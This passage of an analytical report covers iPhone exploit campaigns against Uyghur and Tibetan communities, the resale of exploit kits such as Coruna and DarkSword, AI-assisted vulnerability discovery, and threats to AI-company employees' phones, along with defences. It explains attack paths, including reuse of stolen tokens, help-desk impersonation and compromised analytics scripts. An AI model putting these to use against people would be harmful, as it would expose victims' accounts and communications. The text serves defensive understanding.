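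But p, the chance of exposure, may have been tiny, since few Uyghurs have a security team to examine their phones. If p was 1%, the average cost of the test falls to $20,000. The attackers' carelessness with the stolen data suggests that they expected little scrutiny.

But Tibetan groups were more likely to catch an attack, because they reported suspicious messages. The messages they received carried only an exploit chain that Apple had already patched, while the attackers used zero-days on the community that was less likely to catch them. Attackers testing their tools might do this, but so would any spy who wanted to keep a good exploit working for as long as possible.

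A laboratory can't fully reproduce real phones, which have odd mixtures of apps and settings, poor connections and owners who restart them. An operation on thousands of strangers would teach the developers how often a chain fails and what people click on. The attackers may have dropped chain 4 because it failed too often in use, although its unreliability would have been obvious on test phones too. But developers learn such things from any real operation, without choosing victims for that purpose, which supports the view that these lessons were a by-product of the campaigns.

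Later attacks on other groups may have gone unnoticed, but undetected attacks can't show who was targeted first. Beer wrote of the Uyghur campaign that there were "almost certainly others that are yet to be seen". He was probably right, but those campaigns could have come before the attacks on Uyghurs as easily as after them.

### How Coruna and DarkSword changed hands

In March 2026 Google published reports on two iPhone exploit kits that had each passed among several parties. No published evidence connects either kit to the people who attacked Uyghurs and Tibetans. The kits are a useful comparison because they show how phone exploits spread when they are not known to have been tested on minorities first.

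Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 exploits that formed five full chains for iOS 13 to 17.2.1. Google's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a single chain for iOS 18.4 to 18.7 that used six flaws, three of them as zero-days. Google uses "UNC" and a number to label groups it has not fully identified.

| Kit | User | First seen | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
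| Coruna | A customer of a surveillance company | February 2025 | A few selected people, whom Google did not name |
| Coruna | UNC6353, suspected Russian spies | Summer 2025 | Certain iPhone users who visited hacked Ukrainian websites |
| Coruna | UNC6691, criminals operating from China | End of 2025 | Anyone who opened a fake finance site on a vulnerable iPhone |
| DarkSword | UNC6748 | Early November 2025 | People in Saudi Arabia, through a site imitating Snapchat |
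| DarkSword | PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company, and its customers | Late November 2025 | People in Turkey and later Malaysia |
| DarkSword | UNC6353 | December 2025 | Visitors to hacked Ukrainian websites |

The first known user of the Coruna exploit kit attacked selected people, but the last known users were criminals seeking cryptocurrency. They replaced the kit's spyware with a program that searched notes for phrases such as "bank account" and collected data from 18 wallet apps. Different people almost certainly wrote the exploits and this program, because the comments in the exploits were in native English and the program's log messages were in Chinese. Google learned the kit's name because the criminals put its debugging version online by mistake.

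Even the surveillance company's customer was exploiting flaws that were already known. In February 2025, Google recovered an exploit for a browser flaw that Apple had fixed in January 2024. The kit also exploited two flaws that had been used as zero-days in Operation Triangulation, a campaign that Kaspersky discovered in 2023.

DarkSword is better evidence of a shared supplier, because its users all had effectively the same loader, the program that fetches the exploits in the right order, but seem to have understood it to different degrees. UNC6748's copy contained mistakes. One version did not account for iOS 18.7, which had been out for two months, so it was probably written well before UNC6748 used it. The PARS Defense copy chose the correct exploit for each iOS version and encrypted it on the way to the phone.

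UNC6353 kept a line that marks a phone as already visited, but left out the check that makes the mark useful. A Russian comment beside the line translates as "if uid is still needed, just install it". Whoever wrote the comment was adapting someone else's code and wasn't sure what it did.

Each user also installed different spyware. UNC6748's could record sound through the microphone. UNC6353's copied messages, passwords and location history once and then stopped. Google thought, based on the coding style, that DarkSword's developers had written UNC6353's spyware, so UNC6353 may have received the exploits and spyware together.

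Attacks in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine shared exploits, so an investigator who saw only those exploits might have wrongly blamed one group for all of them. Investigators could make the same mistake with chain 3, which was used on both Uyghurs and Tibetans.

### The Russian-linked watering holes of 2026

The French security company Sekoia described a larger campaign on 4 November 2026. Sekoia's *Poisoned Source* attributes it to APT29, a hacking group that researchers widely link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. *One Hijacked Analytics Script, and Russian iPhone Exploits on Thousands of Websites* (Helme, 2026) describes Sekoia's confidence in that attribution as moderate to high.

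The attackers hacked some websites, including those of a Ukrainian gas producer, a US chemical industry association and a far-right European party. They also built copies of the well-known sites of America250, which is organising the 250th anniversary of US independence, and a London hotel close to several government buildings. Sekoia suggested that the hotel's page was aimed at diplomats and other prominent guests (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian state-linked hackers target iPhone, Android devices in zero-click espionage campaign*).

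The attackers reached most of the websites through a supplier. Between 27 August and 3 September they altered a script from Plerdy, a Ukrainian company whose visitor-tracking tool runs on thousands of sites. Every site that loaded the script passed the attackers' code to its visitors, even though its owner had changed nothing. Helme found 33 such sites in scans from that week, including those of online shops, a supermarket chain and a small hotel. The true number must be higher, since the scans covered only part of the web.

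The code collected nearly 400 details about the visitor's phone and browser, and the attackers' server used them to choose an exploit. On iPhones with iOS 16, the code stole cookies, which can contain access tokens. On iOS 18.5, it used DarkSword and could take messages, photos and passwords. On Android, it attacked old versions of Chrome. Apple and Google had fixed all the flaws before the campaign began. Sekoia did not establish how many phones were hacked or whether the attackers were targeting particular people.

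Lecigne's *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* describes attacks on visitors to Mongolian government websites between November 2023 and July 2024, which Google linked with moderate confidence to APT29, a Russian-linked group. The method closely resembles the attacks on Uyghur websites, with hidden code on pages that people trusted and an exploit for each version of iOS. The attackers could have learned it from Google's detailed posts of 2019, but they hardly needed to, because these "watering hole" attacks were already common on computers and the group had apparently used them on phones before. They also relied on flaws that had already been fixed. According to The Record, Google did not know how they had obtained exploits that commercial vendors had used first.

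DarkSword has since spread even further. In October 2026 Helme found thieves using it to steal cryptocurrency from online shoppers. The thieves had taken over an abandoned tracking domain that shops' websites were still loading.

### Does the trade make a proving ground unnecessary?

An agency that wants to hack an engineer's iPhone can buy an exploit chain that has already worked for other customers, or copy one to use on people who haven't updated their phones. It generally doesn't need to have attacked Uyghurs first. In the known histories of these kits, the exploits moved from surveillance companies and their customers to spies and criminals, and attacks on a particular group were not a step in that process.

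Activists may still be among the first victims. Marczak and colleagues note that governments have often used commercial spyware on activists and journalists, and Google did not say whom Coruna's first known user targeted. If they were the early targets, exploits would often be used against civil society before criminals obtained them. That sequence would look like deliberate testing even if every buyer was only attacking the people it wanted to watch.

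The trade also helps less with the parts of an attack that depend on knowing the victims. A broker's kit doesn't include a convincing Uyghur prayer app or someone who can discuss a self-immolation with a Tibetan human rights worker. Operators learn to do these things on the job, and only some of what they learn applies to other targets. The patience that "Jason Wu" showed over WhatsApp would work on a programmer, but the attackers would need a different story.

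Most of the known evidence therefore suggests that tools used on minorities were later used on others because the attackers shared suppliers, with some learning as a by-product of the earlier attacks. LightSpy now looks like a commercial service with many customers, and several Chinese firms supplied tools or servers for the attacks on Uyghurs and Tibetans. There is very little evidence that attackers deliberately tested tools on minorities before using them on others.

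### AI and the price of a phone exploit

All of this assumes that phone exploits are scarce enough for attackers to ration, trade or test them. AI systems made flaws much easier to find in 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presents five attacks that an unreleased model built from flaws it had found. Previously, only a few specialist teams had combined flaws in this way.

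Two of the five attacks affected phones. The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026) explains that the Safari attack let a web page read data from other sites where the visitor was logged in, such as email. Apple fixed the flaws for iPhones and iPads on 29 June. For reading someone's email, this attack would be nearly as useful as the tokens stolen from Uyghurs' phones, but it did not give access to WhatsApp messages or the phone's location. The Android attack copied photos from a locked phone, but the attacker had to have the phone in hand and connect to it by USB. Unlike the 2019 chains, neither attack took over a whole phone remotely.

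The same model went further on computers, combining four flaws in Chrome to run its own code on a Mac as soon as a page loaded. The attack escaped the browser's sandbox, which is one of the harder steps in hacking a phone. Anthropic reported 62 serious Chrome flaws to Google, 13 of them sandbox escapes.

An attacker might not need a secret AI model. *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a Chrome exploit chain for Windows that the security company XBOW built in six days with a model anyone could use. The chain was worth $250,000, according to the headline.

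OpenAI then released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the company trained the model to find flaws and confirm that they can be exploited, within limits that researchers set. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) also reports 948 exploits for gaining higher privileges on Linux. Android's kernel is based on Linux, but Android restricts what apps can reach, so many would probably not work on a phone.

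*Investigadores descubren 35 vulnerabilidades en iPhone y Mac utilizando GPT-6 Cyber* (Vazquez, 2026) reported that later that month researchers used the model to find 35 flaws in Apple's products, including the iPhone. But a flaw is only the start of an exploit chain, and the 35 were spread across almost all of Apple's products. OpenAI at first gave the model only to a few approved customers because it feared misuse, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). Limits of this kind do not apply to Chinese systems such as the one Qihoo 360 uses to find flaws.

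Easier discovery of flaws had not yet produced a visible wave of iPhone zero-days. *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a flaw Apple fixed in late September, which attackers had used on selected people, was only the second such case of the year, though some attacks will have gone unnoticed. Apple has also made a full attack chain longer, so an AI system that finds one good flaw still needs others to complete the attack. Three of the chains used on Uyghurs went straight from the browser to the kernel, whereas DarkSword had to break into the graphics process and then a media service on the way.

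The same AI systems help Apple and Google find and fix flaws before anyone else uses them, which protects people who update promptly. But attackers can study each fix to find the flaw it repairs, then use that flaw against people who haven't updated. Groß described in 2019 how attackers quickly switched to newly fixed browser flaws, and with AI, less skilled attackers could probably do the same. The Russian-linked campaign shows that exploits for old flaws are still worth using.

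Phone exploits are becoming less scarce, though this is clearer for browser flaws and n-days than for complete zero-day chains. Cheaper exploits would undermine one of the main arguments against deliberate testing. If a chain cost $50,000 to replace instead of $2 million, a 20% chance of exposure would cost the attackers only $10,000 on average, and they could afford to test it on a public website. But they would also have much less reason to test it, because they could use it on their intended targets from the start and replace it when somebody noticed.

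## Technology workers' personal phones as a target

If phone exploits become cheap enough to use freely, employees of AI companies are obvious targets. Governments want to know what these companies are building, and many of the people who know carry a personal phone that their employer doesn't control. But as of early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a hack of an AI company employee's phone.

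### What a staff phone contains

An implant like the one delivered through the Uyghur websites would copy an engineer's messages, contacts and photos and report the phone's location. The messages might include group chats about an unreleased model or colleagues who are thinking of leaving, and the contacts would identify some of the company's other staff.

Some implants also record sound. MOONSHINE could record through the phone's microphone. The 2019 iPhone implant didn't record sound, but Beer found two inactive commands in it named "shot" and "live", so its programmers may have planned to add screenshots and live streaming.

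Spies would value recordings of technology executives' meetings. In October 2026 US federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that the device was hidden in toilet paper. A hacked phone could record the same meetings if an executive brought it along, without anyone having to enter the room to plant a device.

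People also use their phones to prove who they are. An implant can read login codes sent by text message. If it has full control of the phone, it may also be able to copy the secret an authenticator app uses to generate codes, which would let the attacker generate them elsewhere. The attacker also needs the password to use these codes. An access token is more convenient for the attacker because the service issues it after the owner has entered both the password and the code.

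A technology worker's personal phone doesn't normally hold model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each would take up a terabyte, which is more than most phones can hold. Sending it at 50 megabits per second would take about 44 hours. Engineers also don't usually run production systems from a personal phone. OpenAI told AsiaOne that even its main code repository doesn't contain the weights and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls.

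Descriptions of the work are less well contained. Former OpenAI employees complained that much of the company's research documentation was on GitHub and the chat service Slack, though the company has since restricted access to sensitive work. Slack has a phone app, and if a company lets employees open work chat or email on their own phones, a hacked phone exposes whatever its owner can read there.

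### What a stolen token opens

Suppose an engineer at an AI company hasn't updated a personal iPhone for three months and uses it to read a hacked conference website. The site installs an implant, which copies the access token for the engineer's personal email. The phone restarts that night, which removes the implant, but the next morning the attacker uses the token to open the mailbox on another computer, as Beer did with a token from a test phone in 2019.

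The mailbox contains travel bookings, a job offer from a rival company and perhaps a work document that the engineer forwarded to read at home. The attacker can request password resets for other accounts registered to that address, such as a personal cloud drive, and can write to colleagues from an address they recognise. The employer's security controls don't cover these accounts, because they are private.

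They matter once the attacker tries to get into the company's systems.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware key: a small device that must take part in each login | Logging in with a stolen password or code | Reusing a token issued after an earlier login |
| Token tied to a device: the service also demands proof from a secret key in that device's chip | Using a copied token on another computer | Working through the hacked phone while the implant is running |
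| Access only from managed computers: the server checks that the company controls the device | Logins from the attacker's computer or a personal phone | Hacking a managed computer |

A hardware key also defeats most fake login pages. It signs a challenge that includes the address of the site the user is visiting, so a signature made on a fake site won't work on the real one. Six-digit codes lack this protection, because an attacker can take a code typed into a fake page and enter it on the real site.

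With all three controls in place, the intruder in this example would probably reach only the engineer's private accounts. But if the company allows work email on personal phones, the implant may have taken a company token along with the private one. A hardware key would not help, because the engineer had already logged in. The company would need to tie the token to the phone or refuse requests from unmanaged devices.

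The attacker could also phone the company's help desk, pose as the engineer and report a lost hardware key. The attacker would find a home address, a date of birth and a manager's name in the engineer's mailbox. If the help desk accepts these as proof of identity, the attacker can get around the key.

The phone's keychain also stores Wi-Fi passwords. The password for an office network is useful to someone near the building if the company trusts every device on that network. A stolen password does much less damage if the company checks each device and each login separately.

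### The attacks on Google and on a developers' forum

On 12 January 2010 Google announced that it had detected a sophisticated attack on its systems from China in December 2009, and that the hackers had stolen intellectual property. The attack also targeted at least 20 other large companies. Google believed that a main aim was to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. The hackers apparently got into only two accounts, where they could see details such as the creation date and subject lines but not the text of messages.

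Google also found that outsiders had routinely opened the accounts of dozens of people in the United States, Europe and China who campaigned for human rights in China. The outsiders had probably got the passwords through phishing or malware on the users' computers, without breaking into Google.

The attack on Google used a zero-day in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. The New York Times later reported that the attack began when an employee in China clicked a link in an instant message, and that the hackers took code from the system that controlled logins to Google's services. Afterwards, Google stopped treating its office network as safe and began checking the user and device on every request.

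In this case, the hackers wanted Google's code and the activists' mail at the same time, and breaking into the company was one way to reach the activists. That doesn't fit the idea that hackers practise on activists before moving on to technology companies. An engineer who can see customers' data may be a target because of who those customers are.

The second precedent is a watering-hole attack. In early 2013 attackers altered iPhoneDevSDK, a forum for people who write iPhone apps, so that it exploited a zero-day in Java, a program that many browsers then used. The forum infected the work computers of Facebook and Apple employees who visited it. Facebook said its infected laptops had been fully updated. Its security staff discovered the attack when they noticed a suspicious web domain in the company's network records and traced it to an employee's laptop. Facebook said it had found no evidence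 that user data was compromised, and Apple said it had found no evidence that data had left its network.

In 2015 Symantec and Kaspersky separately linked the attack to a group that stole secrets from companies in several industries. Symantec thought the group was after money and probably didn't work for a government. Some early commentary had blamed China, but the evidence never supported this well.

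Both attacks were on computers, but the 2013 case shows that attackers can use a small website for a professional community to get into very large companies, much as hackers used the Uyghur websites to get into people's phones.

### The disputed iPhone crashes of 2025

The closest thing to a public report of phone attacks on AI company staff came in June 2025 from iVerify, which sells software for detecting phone spyware. The company described unusual crashes on iPhones belonging to people connected with political campaigns, news organisations, governments and AI companies in the United States and Europe. It believed some of the crashes came from a zero-click attack through iMessage.

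The suspected flaw was in the feature that sends a person's chosen name and picture to their contacts. iVerify thought an attacker could send a rapid series of these updates to make the phone use memory it had already freed. Several of the 2019 exploits relied on the same general type of error. Apple fixed the flaw in iOS 18.3 in January 2025.

The crashes were extremely rare in iVerify's records, which covered about 50,000 phones. iVerify identified six phones as probable targets and saw signs of a successful attack on two. On one phone, files connected with message attachments changed or disappeared within about 20 seconds of the crash. Another belonged to a senior European official who received a spyware warning from Apple about a month later. But iVerify recovered no exploit or implant and acknowledged that it had no conclusive proof.

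Apple rejected the claim. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, cited unpublished company data that he said pointed to an ordinary software bug, and said Apple knew of no credible sign of an attack.

iVerify considered it significant that the crashes appeared only on the phones of people at high risk. How significant depends on its customers. If 10% of the monitored phones had belonged to such people, the chance of six random crashes all happening on their phones would be one in a million (0.1⁶). If the share had been 80%, the chance would be about 26% (0.8⁶). A company that sells spyware detection presumably has many high-risk customers. The same problem weakens the suggested link to China, which rested on the victims' being people of interest to the Chinese government.

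The missing files are stronger evidence of an attack than the crashes, but a bug in how the phone handles messages might also damage files. The suspicion of an attack is reasonable but unproven. Even if iVerify was right, it didn't say which AI companies were involved or show that either of the two phones with signs of a successful hack belonged to their staff.

Firmer evidence comes from another part of the technology industry. In Operation Triangulation, attackers used invisible iMessage attachments to infect several dozen iPhones belonging to employees of Kaspersky, a security company. Kaspersky noticed because it monitored the Wi-Fi network that staff used for their mobile devices. It isn't an AI company, and it didn't say who was responsible, but governments or their suppliers may well consider technology workers worth a zero-click attack.

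Apple regularly warns people it believes have been targeted with mercenary spyware, which companies sell to governments. iClarified's *Apple Sends Spyware Threat Alerts to Users in 110 Countries* (2026) reports a wave of these warnings in August. Apple doesn't publish the recipients' names or employers, so AI company employees could have been among them.

### The phishing of AI policy experts in 2026

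In a better-documented case from July 2026, a group emailed AI experts under the names of real people, without using a phone exploit. *Researchers find Chinese hacking campaigns targeting AI firms, Asian governments* (Greig, 2026) describes an investigation of the group by the email security company Proofpoint, which calls it TA419 and considers it aligned with China. The group sent the first emails on 8 July under the name of Lynne Edwards Parker, a former White House science official, and later ones under the name of Heidi Crebo-Rediker, a foreign policy expert.

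The emails invited people to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or contribute to a Senate report on AI export controls, neither of which existed. The first message contained nothing harmful and asked for a reply. Anyone who replied received a link that led, through several other addresses, to a fake login page for OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service.

Despite the headline, the recipients Greig describes worked at universities, think tanks and law firms. The attackers seem to have been looking for information about American AI policy rather than the technology itself. These experts may also be easier to attack than engineers at an AI company, because a small think tank is less likely to require hardware keys and the experts routinely receive invitations from strangers.

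SecurityWeek's *Details Emerge on Chinese Hacking Operation Impersonating US Lawmaker* describes a campaign from July and August 2025 in which the Chinese group TA415 wrote to people working on trade and US-China relations. The group tried to set up remote access to their computers through Visual Studio Code, a legitimate programming tool, so it didn't need conventional malware.

Brown and colleagues also note that Proofpoint had seen GLITTER CARP, which phished exiled Uyghur, Tibetan and Hong Kong activists, use the same infrastructure against other targets of interest to the Chinese government. This is stronger evidence of shared operators than in most of the phone cases. But it doesn't show that the group practised on the activists first, and a contractor that specialises in breaking into email accounts would naturally have several kinds of target.

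### Easier ways to spy on an AI company

A phone exploit is expensive compared with phishing, and it gives the attacker little direct access to the most valuable systems. An attacker who wants an engineer's email can start with a fake login page and lose almost nothing if the engineer recognises it. But an exploit sent to the wrong person may end up with Apple, which can then patch the flaw.

An insider can take information that never reaches a phone. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets for the benefit of China. Ding had copied files about Google's AI chips and data centres from the company's network to a personal cloud account. Alfozan was in contact with a Saudi royal about a job at a new AI venture, and allegedly used an internal AI tool at OpenAI to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. An outsider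 who had hacked an employee's phone would have struggled to run that search if the tool accepted only managed computers.

*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve watching its own staff. In a filing before its stock market listing, the company wrote that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that state-backed actors might pressure employees.

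Attackers can also target the companies' servers and suppliers. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes a security test in which the firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a startup's claim that its agents exploited flaws in business software Anthropic was using. Neither attack involved an employee's phone, and anyone who can reach private code this way has little reason to use an iPhone exploit to get it.

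Attackers can get even cloud tokens without hacking a phone. The law firm Paul Hastings cites the 2023 case of Storm-0558, a Chinese group that used forged tokens to read senior officials' email. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let it create tokens for many accounts without hacking each official's devices.

A phone is the better target when a spy wants to learn about a person. It can show whom an executive meets, what a policy adviser says in private, or which engineer has debts or relatives in China. This information could help a government recruit or threaten an insider, so a phone attack might be a first step towards one of the other methods. A company that investigated only the later theft might never discover the hacked phone.

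### How technology workers differ from exile communities

Technology workers probably update their phones sooner than most people, since they tend to own recent models and hear about security flaws early. This protects them well against old exploits such as the one that installed INSOMNIA, but large companies always have some employees who update late. If a company has 5,000 employees and 98% of them install each update within a month, 100 phones are still open to a flaw that Apple fixed a month ago. Some developers also postpone updates so they can test an app on an older version of iOS.

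Technology workers have less need for unofficial apps, because the official ones usually support their languages. But programmers constantly install code packages and tools written by strangers, usually on computers. An attacker who wanted something like the fake Uyghur keyboard to use against them would be more likely to tamper with one of these than to write a phone app.

Websites that reach technology workers and few other people are also harder to find. Much of what these workers read is on large, closely watched sites. A dozen Uyghur news and cultural sites, with fewer resources for security, could reach a sizeable part of a small diaspora. Still, the 2013 attack worked through a specialist forum, and the Plerdy attack of 2026 showed that hackers can reach many websites through one supplier. Hackers might also use conference pages, local news sites or the website of a café near the office.

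Technology workers may not have much better access to forensic help than Tibetans do. AI companies have security teams and can pay specialists, and Kaspersky's experience shows how much a well-monitored office network can reveal. But a personal phone spends much of its time on other networks, and employees may not want their employer to search their photos and messages. Tibetans can take a suspicious message to TibCERT, while an engineer may have only their employer to turn to.

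Some technology workers belong to the communities these campaigns target. A Uyghur programmer at an AI company might use community chat channels at home and handle confidential research at work. Attackers could reach that person with a fake prayer app that would not interest the programmer's colleagues. An employer that bases its security advice on what a typical engineer does would miss this risk.

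### Updates and their limits

Installing updates promptly is still the most useful defence, because most of the attacks researchers have found rely on old flaws. The Russian-linked attackers Sekoia exposed in November 2026 used iPhone flaws that Apple had fixed between May 2024 and February 2026, according to *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community.

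An old phone may show that it is up to date while running an old system that gets only some of the fixes. The article also found that the campaign's attack on iOS 16 used two flaws, one of which doesn't appear in any of the three notices it checked for Apple's later iOS 16.7 updates. This doesn't prove that phones on those updates remained vulnerable, since Apple had fixed the other flaw and the attack may have needed both. By 8 November 2026, anyone with an iPhone 11 or later could install iOS 27.2.

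Android owners have to update the system and the browser separately, and manufacturers and mobile networks affect when system updates arrive. Two engineers who install every update immediately may therefore have different levels of protection.

Installing updates promptly gives less protection against a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available, such as the iPhone flaw that Apple fixed in September. *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Meta's product security team had told Apple about the flaw. Updating limits how long attackers can use such a flaw after the fix, but people who may be early targets also need other protection.

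### Lockdown Mode and memory protection

Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced in 2022, switches off features that attackers have often exploited. It blocks most message attachments, link previews and some web technologies, as well as FaceTime calls from people the owner hasn't recently called. One of the blocked web technologies translates a page's code into faster instructions. The attackers in Hong Kong exploited this part of Safari in 2020, and exploits for that kind of flaw don't work when the feature is off.

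There is some evidence that Lockdown Mode works. According to MacRumors, the exploit kit Coruna checks for the mode and stops running if it is on. This may be because the exploits would fail, or because the developers wanted to avoid people careful enough to use the mode, who might have their phones examined. In the second case, the protection would depend partly on the attackers' caution.

Lockdown Mode can also help when someone else has the phone. Schneier's *iPhone Lockdown Mode Protects Washington Post Reporter* covers a case in which the FBI couldn't get into a journalist's iPhone. Keeping out someone who has the phone is a different problem from stopping a remote attack, so success at one is weak evidence of success at the other.

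Apple also introduced Memory Integrity Enforcement with the iPhone 17 in 2025. The phone gives each block of memory a hidden tag with one of 16 values, and a program must supply the matching tag to access the block. If an exploit writes past the end of one block into the next, or uses memory that the system has freed and reassigned, the tags will usually differ and the phone will stop the program. An attacker who had to guess one tag at random would succeed about once in 16 attempts, or about once in 256 if the attack required guessing two. Failed guesses also cause crashes that an investigator may notice.

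Many of the flaws in the 2019 chains were of these kinds. The protection would have made them much harder to exploit, though attackers can look for ways to learn the tags or for flaws that don't involve memory.

### Calif's demonstration of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 the security research team Calif posted a video of an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro with Lockdown Mode on. *Blockierungsmodus geknackt* ("Lockdown Mode cracked") (Rechsteiner, 2026) gives the fullest account. The phone ran a version of iOS older than 27.2. Its user accepted a PDF through AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files to nearby devices, and an animation made by Calif soon appeared on the screen. The team then installed iOS 27.2. When the phone restarted, the animation was back by the time the passcode screen appeared.

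Unlike the 2019 implant, Calif's code survived a restart. Stefan Esser, a German researcher on the team, said it also survives an update because the flaw it uses is somewhere the update doesn't touch. In Lockdown Mode, the phone opens such PDFs in Apple's Preview app and turns on extra memory protection there that is otherwise off. The team found a way around that protection too.

Adorno (2026) points out in *Hackers Jailbreak iPhone In Lockdown Mode* that the user in the video had to accept the file, so the attack wasn't zero-click. By default, iPhones accept AirDrop files only from the owner's contacts. The owner can allow strangers for ten minutes at a time, but an unknown sender must also enter a six-digit code supplied by the recipient, according to MacTechNews' *Apples Lockdown-Modus geknackt*. A spy would therefore need to be nearby and have the target's cooperation, or control the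 device of someone the target knows.

The attack would be more dangerous if it also worked through a web page. Esser said PDFs from Safari open in the same app, but the video doesn't show that route. It is also unclear whether the attack can infect a phone that already has iOS 27.2.

Calif released no technical details with the video, and MacTrast, cited by anoni.net, suggested that the team could have faked it or prepared the phone beforehand. That seems unlikely, since Calif's *iPhone* (2026) had already listed several demonstrations the team gave at the Hexacon security conference in Paris on 16 October, including a one-click attack through Signal. iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* reports that an Apple update then affected a jailbreak that bypassed the memory protection. According to Esser, the October attack also worked in Lockdown Mode.

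The anoni.net article reported finding no response from Apple as of 8 November. Rechsteiner, writing four days later, could cite only a March statement in which Apple told TechCrunch that it knew of no successful mercenary spyware attack on a device in Lockdown Mode. Calif's video doesn't contradict this, because the team was demonstrating a flaw rather than spying on anyone. But the statement covers only attacks Apple knows about. Esser dismissed such claims as mainly marketing and said Lockdown Mode can switch off features, tighten protections or turn a zero-click attack into a one-click one.

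MacTechNews says Calif submitted a bug report to Apple, while Rechsteiner says the team hadn't yet sent Apple the details of the flaw that lets the attack survive an update. Both could be right if the bug report covered a different flaw. Until Apple fixes the flaw that lets the attack survive, updating may not remove an infection of this kind.

Calif also used AI to look for flaws. Rechsteiner reports that the team had access to an unreleased OpenAI model and that the model could help create zero-click and one-click attacks within hours. iVerify argued earlier in 2026 that AI had made it easier to find bugs but not to turn them into iPhone exploits, at least for people relying on public information. Calif's success doesn't refute this, because its experts had private knowledge as well as the model, but it suggests that AI can save a lot of time for teams that already know how to attack an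 iPhone.

Lockdown Mode is still worth using for people at high risk because it removes many ways into the phone, although Calif showed that a skilled team can find another.

### Android's equivalent, and separate work phones

Google's closest equivalent is Advanced Protection, which it added to Android 16 in 2025. This mode blocks apps from unknown sources, turns on memory tagging where the phone and app support it, and restarts a phone that has stayed locked for three days. The mode would have blocked many of the altered apps shared in Uyghur and Tibetan chat channels, though some of the fake apps were in Google's store. Android phones vary more than iPhones, so the protection differs by model.

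A separate work phone can reduce what an attacker gets from either device. The employer can require updates on it, limit which apps people install and keep company tokens off employees' personal phones. Bradbury (2026) argues in *The era of permissive BYOD policies may be coming to an end* that kits such as Coruna and DarkSword challenge the common practice of using personal phones for work ("bring your own device").

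Apple says that an iPhone in Lockdown Mode can't join a company's management system, but one that has already joined remains under management after the owner switches the mode on. A company that wants both management and Lockdown Mode should therefore enrol the phone first.

A second phone doesn't protect the engineer's private mailbox, and people get around the separation when it is inconvenient. For example, colleagues may still discuss work in a personal Signal group because everyone is already there. If the engineer takes both phones into a confidential meeting, an implant on the personal one can record the conversation even if the work phone is secure. For the most sensitive meetings, leaving every phone outside the room is cheaper than any of these defences and works against exploits that defenders don't yet know about.
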